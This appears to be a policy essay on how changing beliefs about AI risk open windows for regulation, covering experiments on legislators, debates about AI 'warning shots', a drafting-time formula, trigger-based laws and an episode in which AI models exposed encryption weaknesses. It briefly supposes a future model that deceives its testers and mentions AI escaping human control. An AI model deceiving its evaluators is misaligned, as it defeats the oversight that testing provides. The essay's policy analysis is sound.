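Even specialists misjudged how quickly a government might act. In the survey wave that closed on June 10, the expert panel's median forecast was a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days later, the American government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released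 the models. Still, it was close to a step that most of the panel had thought was years away. Some members had argued that governments would leave such decisions to the companies, a view that Anthropic's choice to hold back the first Mythos seemed to support.

The most serious gap is in the belief column, where every survey covers researchers, forecasters or the public. The national security survey can't fill this gap because there is no earlier round to compare it with. The attention column for 2026 relies on news reports because there is no full-year count of legislative mentions yet.

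### Experiments on legislators and the public

A survey can show that alarmed people support regulation, but not that alarm caused their support. To test whether it did, experimenters have to randomly choose who gets which information.

In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy. Some messages contained expert information and others told a story. The researchers measured engagement, for instance by recording who clicked on the links. Stories drew about as much engagement as expert information.

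That result makes the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation less surprising. Coxon gave Congress little technical information that it couldn't find elsewhere, but he did give it a story about a researcher who quit because he feared for everyone's life. The experiment also suggests that campaigners can be both interesting and accurate. But clicking a link takes a second and doesn't commit a legislator to anything. Legislators may open a message about AI out of curiosity, or an assistant who handles their email may open it. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT, when most state legislators had little reason to have a settled opinion on AI, which probably made them easier to interest.

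In three experiments with more than 10,000 people in total, headlines about catastrophic AI risks made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report the experiments in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They were testing the common objection that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. Kamala Harris raised a similar concern in a speech in London in 2023. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or AI's benefits, and every group was more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

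The experiment on newspaper readers is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, where time is limited. A committee that uses its last hearing slot before an election for superintelligence can't also hold a hearing on biased hiring software. The Senate's two-month search for a bill in 2026 concentrated on catastrophic risks, and the experiment can't show what that displaced. The participants also read headlines only once, while officials in 2023 heard the same warnings repeatedly from people they respected.

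The Schiffs varied the kind of message, and Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of danger, so neither experiment directly tested a belief about capability. To isolate capability, an experimenter could show some legislators a demonstration of a new model's abilities, without mentioning risks, and then ask every legislator in the study about safety rules and subsidies. If the demonstration raised support for subsidies as much as support for safety rules, that would help explain why AlphaGo led to an industrial programme in South Korea.

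No experiment has changed national leaders' beliefs about AI capability and then measured the effect on policy. There are too few leaders to divide into groups, and they talk to each other, so a warning given to one senator soon reaches the rest. Natural comparisons don't help much either. Senators who attended Bernie Sanders's private briefing in September 2026 are hard to compare with those who stayed away, because the ones who came had chosen to and were probably more interested already. That same day, Rand Paul blocked John Kennedy's kill-switch bill, so there was no roll call to compare.

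A more modest study could survey the same legislators and staff every few months, asking when they expect AI to reach a few clearly defined abilities, how dangerous they think such AI would be, and which measures they would support. It would still not prove what caused a new law. It would also have to start before the next shift in belief, because researchers can't measure officials' earlier beliefs after they have changed.

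## What scenarios and plans say about the next change of belief

Several writers have tried to work out what would become possible the next time powerful people change their minds about AI. Nobody knows when that will be, but their arguments and rehearsals can show which plans rely on governments doing something they failed to do in 2026.

### Risk awareness moments

Oliver Guest describes a risk awareness moment as a time when alarm makes extreme measures possible but not inevitable. Guest counts a measure as extreme if politicians would normally find it unthinkable or if it would be very burdensome. Guest's examples are the pause requested in the 2023 open letter and detailed monitoring of what the largest computing clusters are doing.

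As defined, a risk awareness moment can have any cause. A catastrophic failure, a film or a speech could frighten people overnight, or concern could build slowly through a long run of impressive results. A warning shot, by contrast, is a particular incident, and it may persuade nobody. Some groups may never have a risk awareness moment, because AI could advance too quickly for them to change their minds.

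According to Guest, alarming people sooner helps if a useful measure needs their support, but does harm if it draws attention to AI's power, attracts reckless developers and shortens the time left for safety work. People may also fear the wrong danger. For example, voters frightened of faulty AI in nuclear weapons systems might demand rules for those systems without worrying about AI escaping human control.

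The events of 2026 only partly fit the definition. Alarm spread among AI companies' employees and members of Congress, but strong legislation was not feasible because a veto was likely. Officials also forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June, months before alarm in Congress peaked. A few people who already have the legal power to take drastic action may be able to do so even if no one else is alarmed.

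### Would a warning shot change much?

*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI system could misbehave visibly before it was capable of irreversible damage. People who feared AI used to assume that it would seem fine until it was suddenly too late. According to the post, that now looks less likely because AI's abilities are uneven and may advance more slowly than early writers expected. Hardly anyone is planning for such a warning, and the post describes ambiguous incidents as especially neglected.

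*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* gives a reason to start preparing early. Its author immediately took ChatGPT as a warning, having already spent years working out what a talking computer would mean for safety. People who have not done that thinking can watch the same event and learn little from it. According to the post, several earlier warnings failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening.

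Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, thought that governments had already failed an easier test. His argument in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) has five steps:

1. COVID-19 was a warning shot about dangerous biology. It cost trillions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.
2. Restricting gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, should then have been easy. Governments often pay for the laboratories, and few people have a stake in the work.
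3. Advocates tried hard to make governments more sensible about such risks and achieved approximately nothing.
4. AI is a much harder case, because enormous commercial interests favour going ahead and the argument for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.
5. Anyone who expects governments to respond well to an AI warning therefore has to explain why sensible advisers will have so much more influence than they had in 2021.

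The comparison works whether or not COVID-19 came from a laboratory, because the pandemic showed what a new virus could do. Soares considered two reasons for hope. Governments might only need to do something small, such as not breaking up a careful company just before it succeeds, or today's advisers might gain influence as they become more senior. He had some sympathy for the second but doubted that these advisers have much real effect.

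The replies to Soares focused on the claim that advocates had achieved nothing. One commenter had found it easy to influence policy in Britain during the pandemic. Another said Congress had dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a spending bill, partly because nobody had organised public support for it. A third thought smaller sums had survived. Others pointed out that governments had acted on the Y2K computer bug and after the September 11 attacks. Soares's defenders answered that those successes are not enough, because AI would require governments to perform better than they ever have.

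Soares also judged the effort after less than two years, but another commenter wrote that experienced campaigners allow six to ten years for a major reform. In May 2025, about five years after the pandemic began, Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy. The order covered only research that the United States paid for. It was some progress, but a response that takes five years is too slow to help with a technology that changes every few months.

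Soares was largely right about legislation, since Congress passed no law on advanced AI after the July break-ins. He was too pessimistic about executives and officials who could act without Congress, as the government's testing agreements and OpenAI's training pauses showed. In 2022 a commenter's prediction market gave a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028, and what happened in the summer of 2026 looks very much like such an event.

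The evidence for preparing in advance is also mixed. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had a testing bill ready almost a year before September 2026, but it did not advance. The federal testing center also existed beforehand, and officials did use it. Preparation seems to have helped where someone with authority was willing to use what was ready.

### Four ways belief could change next

What becomes possible also depends on what people come to believe. The table compares four shifts, using the earlier episodes as a guide.

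| Shift | Easier | Harder | Who gains | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capability demonstration that nobody can deny | Government testing, limits on access, defences for whatever is threatened, research money | Any slowdown that applies to only one country | Leading AI companies and security agencies | Mythos in 2026; AlphaGo in South Korea |
| A harmful incident | Incident reporting, liability, outside audits | Purely voluntary rules; measures against unrelated dangers | Campaigners and agencies with drafts ready | The break-ins of July 2026, though they did little visible harm |
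| A rival country takes the lead | Export controls, subsidies, military spending, tighter laboratory security | Pauses, audits, state laws | Domestic AI companies and the armed forces | DeepSeek's R1 in 2025; Japan's Fifth Generation project |
| Disappointment after stagnation or a market crash | Rules against relying on faulty systems | Money and rules justified by what future AI might do | Critics of AI's reliability; officials looking for savings | The late 1980s; GPT-5 in a mild form |

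A demonstration of AI capability can make people want both more AI and more protection from it. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence agencies, from the United States and four allied countries, warned that the timeline for AI-assisted cyberattacks was months, not years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The agencies also told leaders to use AI deliberately to strengthen their defences. A company that sells the most capable model can profit from both the warning and the advice to use AI.

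The effect of an incident depends on who is hurt and whose AI caused the harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the summer's breaches led some technology and government leaders to renew calls for curbs on AI. But the victims were mostly organisations that voters never deal with. If an AI agent shut down a hospital, patients would complain to their representatives and lawyers would sue. If criminals used a model that anyone can download, legislators would probably aim new rules at open models, which would benefit companies that keep their models private. Those companies would have to defend themselves if one of their own agents had caused the damage.

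A rival's lead is the worst of the four for anyone who wants a country to restrain its own developers. It might still help negotiations, because a country that has fallen behind has more reason to want limits on the leader. American officials who refused a pause because of China might ask for one if China were ahead, but China would then have less reason to agree.

If AI progress disappoints, it would be easier to argue that AI is unreliable and harder to argue that it might take control. A market crash would also hurt safety work directly, since much of its private funding comes from technology fortunes, and companies short of cash could cut staff who don't bring in revenue. But some agreements might become easier to reach, because a government that doubts superintelligence is possible gives up little by promising not to build it. A period of low expectations would therefore be a sensible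 time to negotiate limits that would matter later.

### Rehearsals

*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) describes lessons from 26 games about the "day after" artificial general intelligence, which the research institute RAND organised around two scenarios of deep economic disruption. Participants listed the capabilities, playbooks and other preparations they thought were needed to get through a period when "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse". When players try to use a power or a plan that does not exist, they discover the gap without going through a real crisis. The games can't show that the disruption will happen, though, and the list of preparations consists of participants' opinions.

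Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) relays an Axios report that senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were rehearsing for anger from the public and Washington after a disaster. They thought the most likely disaster was a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. According to Lawson's *The Day After 2* (2026), they expected it within six to twelve months and were "racing to educate members of Congress".

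Lawson, who studies how people talk about cybersecurity, recognised the story. He argues that for thirty years American experts have described a cyber catastrophe as inevitable, assumed that the public would panic, and predicted that only the aftermath would make Washington act. Reporters then treat the experts' worry as evidence of the threat. He is right that rehearsing a disaster is no evidence of how likely it is, but it is still worth rehearsing for unlikely events, as people do with fire drills.

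If companies have spent months preparing for the aftermath and legislators have not, Congress may begin with the companies' draft. The companies were preparing partly to protect themselves, while the RAND games at least collected recommendations for policymakers and the public.

### The encryption announcement of December 2026

When beliefs about AI changed suddenly in December 2026, a plan concerning encryption was almost complete. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key and check the bank's digital signature. This is secure because it relies on mathematical problems that would take too long to solve. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind most current methods, so NIST, the American standards agency, looked for replacements based on different problems. It published the first finished standards for this "post-quantum"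 cryptography in August 2024. Physics World's *NIST publishes first set of ‘finalized’ post-quantum encryption standards* describes the work as an eight-year effort.

Officials kept changing their minds about how quickly the government should switch to post-quantum cryptography, but nobody had to redo the standards each time. A 2022 memorandum gave the government until 2035. In January 2025 Biden told agencies to switch "as soon as practicable". *Trump administration revises post-quantum cryptography taskings in new cyber EO* (Livesay, 2025) reported that Trump removed that instruction in June. On June 22, 2026, Trump set new federal deadlines of December 31, 2030 for agreeing on keys and December 31, 2031 for digital signatures. According to The Hacker News (2026), the order described the risk that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they have a quantum computer.

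Then AI models found weaknesses in existing cryptographic methods. On December 2, the NSA and two other federal offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The offices linked the danger to the models' ability to solve previously unsolved mathematical problems, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch.

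Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). On December 3 NIST (2026) told organisations to speed up their planned transition, starting with high-risk systems. On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies moved up their own transition, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

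Officials could respond quickly because they mostly had to change dates. The replacement encryption methods already had names and published instructions, and an existing rule required new equipment for national security systems to use them from January 1 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The June order had also given agencies tasks with deadlines, including 270 days to propose contract terms that would make suppliers accept reports of cryptographic flaws, according to the legal summary *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*.

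Proposals to make AI itself safer had no such agreed text. In September senators were still arguing about what a duty of care would require, who would enforce it and whether state laws would remain in force. SecurityWeek observed that the binding encryption deadlines came shortly after Trump's order creating a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models. The same president signed both in the same month, so a change of government can't explain the difference.

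The effort to replace old encryption had little opposition as well as a ready plan. Replacing encryption costs money, but it doesn't stop any company from selling its best model, and neither party had campaigned against it. A finished plan to license frontier models would have met much stronger opposition. The encryption case therefore shows how fast a government can move when a solution exists and almost everyone accepts it, but not how much each condition contributed to the speed.

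Luck also helped. NIST had designed the standards to resist quantum computers, and AI threatened the older methods those standards were already meant to replace. In July Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, as long as it didn't also break the new methods. On November 30 Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Otto reports that it found no practical attack but left the company somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run. NIST remained confident. If AI had broken the new methods too, officials would have had a timetable for moving to standards that no longer worked.

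### A time budget

The encryption case suggests a simple calculation. If a window lasts W months and drafting a measure takes D months, the measure can pass only if D is less than W. Two additions make this more realistic. Let P be the months of drafting that people finish before the window opens, and A the months needed to get the draft adopted. The condition becomes:

D − P + A < W

Suppose a bill takes twelve months to draft and three to pass, and the window after a crisis lasts six. To pass the bill in time, drafters must have done more than nine months of work before the crisis. If they start on the day it happens, the window will close before they finish the draft, however alarmed everyone is.

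The table applies this to cases from 2023 and 2026, counting from the event that seems to have started each one.

| Measure | Starting event | Time taken | What existed beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 11 months | A 1950 law and guidance already in preparation | Signed |
| Britain's AI Safety Institute | ChatGPT | 11 months | A 2021 proposal for similar work | Set up |
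| EU rules for general-purpose models | ChatGPT | 20 months | A 2021 bill and weaker drafts from 2022 | Became law |
| US licensing law | ChatGPT | More than 9 months to reach an outline | No agreed text | Never passed |
| Trump's June order | Mythos, April 2026 | 8 weeks | A federal testing center | Signed; voluntary for developers |
| Senate duty-of-care bill | Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | 3 weeks, unfinished | Talks already under way | Stalled |
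| White House accord | Coxon's resignation | 3 weeks | Several proposals for outside audits | Signed; voluntary |
| Faster change of encryption | Private reports from AI companies, by October 2026 | About 2 months | Finished standards and deadlines | Under way |

The starting date for encryption is an estimate. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a source who said Anthropic's research on the subject had been on hold since October. According to the report, the companies stopped at the NSA's request, so officials probably had weeks to prepare before they told the public.

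The time needed to adopt a bill was the bigger obstacle in Congress in 2026. The report that the window before the midterms was essentially shut came only eight days after Coxon's resignation and eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill needed little more drafting, but a likely veto could make adoption take longer than any window. Executive orders and company promises need no vote, which helps explain why they made up most of that year's results.

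Nobody knows W in advance, but a rough guess shows the value of preparation. If a window is equally likely to last two, six or twelve months, a measure with nine months of work left can pass in one case out of three. If its supporters do four of those months of work beforehand, it can pass in two cases out of three. In practice, the work often takes longer than this. One reply to Soares cites an eight-year, $100 million campaign by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, which helped win a law allowing Medicare to negotiate drug prices. Reforms on that scale cannot be started and finished inside any window in the table.

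AI itself may also shorten the window. Guest points out that a system powerful enough to frighten a government into extreme measures may soon be followed by one powerful enough to cause an irreversible catastrophe.

The formula leaves out how W and D affect each other. An agreed draft can keep a window open by giving politicians something to vote on, and a weak measure passed quickly can close it.

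### What can go wrong with crisis policy

Moving quickly can cause harm even when the plan is good. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that a hurried change of encryption will be more expensive and disruptive than a planned one and could take important systems offline. The Y2K repairs, by contrast, followed years of planning and testing. Neither the government nor the companies named the affected algorithms, so experts had to guess from hints in the NSA's guidance. A hospital that doesn't know which of its systems are weak can't easily decide what to replace first.

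Rules written in a crisis also tend to address the event that prompted them. If the next danger after Mythos is a model that deceives its testers, the June order's process for measuring cyberattacks will be of limited help.

The strongest example of concentrated power comes from the same encryption episode. Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and let the agency see any significant findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already stopped such research at the NSA's request. The replacement encryption standards had taken eight years of work, but these restrictions apparently had no settled legal form. Reuters could not determine whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

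The NSA's job includes breaking codes, so it has a reason to keep secret some weaknesses that the public should know about. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work. Another drawback is the delay, which had reached nearly two months at Anthropic, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Soghoian expects foreign companies to carry on with the research, and told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". In the 1990s the American government tried to control advanced encryption programs and failed. Sam Altman disagreed with the critics, saying the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking because it is important to national security.

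Backlash is harder to measure, but expensive rules give opponents something to organise against, especially if the disaster never comes. Premature alarm also damages credibility. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. That message is hard to get across, and Bitcoin's price fell sharply anyway. In August more than 100 companies had warned of a "limited window" of months to strengthen cyber defences (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). If October 2027 passes without a major attack, the executives' forecast of six to twelve months could look mistaken and sceptics will be able to quote it, even if successful defences were the reason no attack came.

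### Laws that wait for a trigger

One proposed remedy is a trigger-based law, which legislators pass in advance but which imposes duties only when a stated condition is met. For example, a law could require a developer to stop releasing a model if two independent laboratories found that it could disable a power grid without human help. The duty would end once both laboratories confirmed that the developer had fixed the problem.

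A trigger-based law suits people who disagree about when powerful AI will arrive. A senator who thinks such a model is fifty years away gives up little by voting for the law, while one who expects it next year gets protection. The White House's 2016 report recommended that officials watch for milestones, but it didn't require anyone to act when one was reached. A trigger-based law would add that requirement. In the time budget, drafting and adoption would both move to before the window opens.

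Choosing the trigger for such a law is difficult. A computing threshold like the EU's is easy to check but, as Governor Newsom objected, may miss a small, dangerous model. A test for dangerous abilities measures the danger more directly, but a company could avoid the duty by not testing thoroughly. The law would therefore have to require outside testing, one of the measures Congress could not agree on in 2026. Someone must also decide whether the condition has been met, and will be under great pressure when doing so.

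Under the terrorism insurance program Congress created after the September 11 attacks, the government shares insurers' losses from a future attack only if it certifies the attack as terrorism and the losses pass a set amount. The government has also for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, recommends the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The estimates would be rough because there are few past losses to learn from, and no policy could cover human extinction. They would still give legislators a figure to debate before a crisis.

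Institutions set up before a crisis leave less work to do during it, provided they have the right job. The federal testing center and NIST both already had staff and methods when officials needed them. Soghoian thinks NIST, not the NSA, should speak for the government on weaknesses in encryption, and that independent cryptographers should be free to discuss them. That would separate the people who warn the public from those who may want to exploit the weaknesses.

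A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, limits the damage from a poorly designed emergency rule. But legislators may keep renewing the rule, as Congress has done with the terrorism insurance programme it created in 2002 for three years. A useful safeguard could also expire during a year of disappointment with AI, when few people believe they will need it. Legislators could guard against this by letting the duties on developers lapse while keeping the testing and the trigger that would reinstate them.
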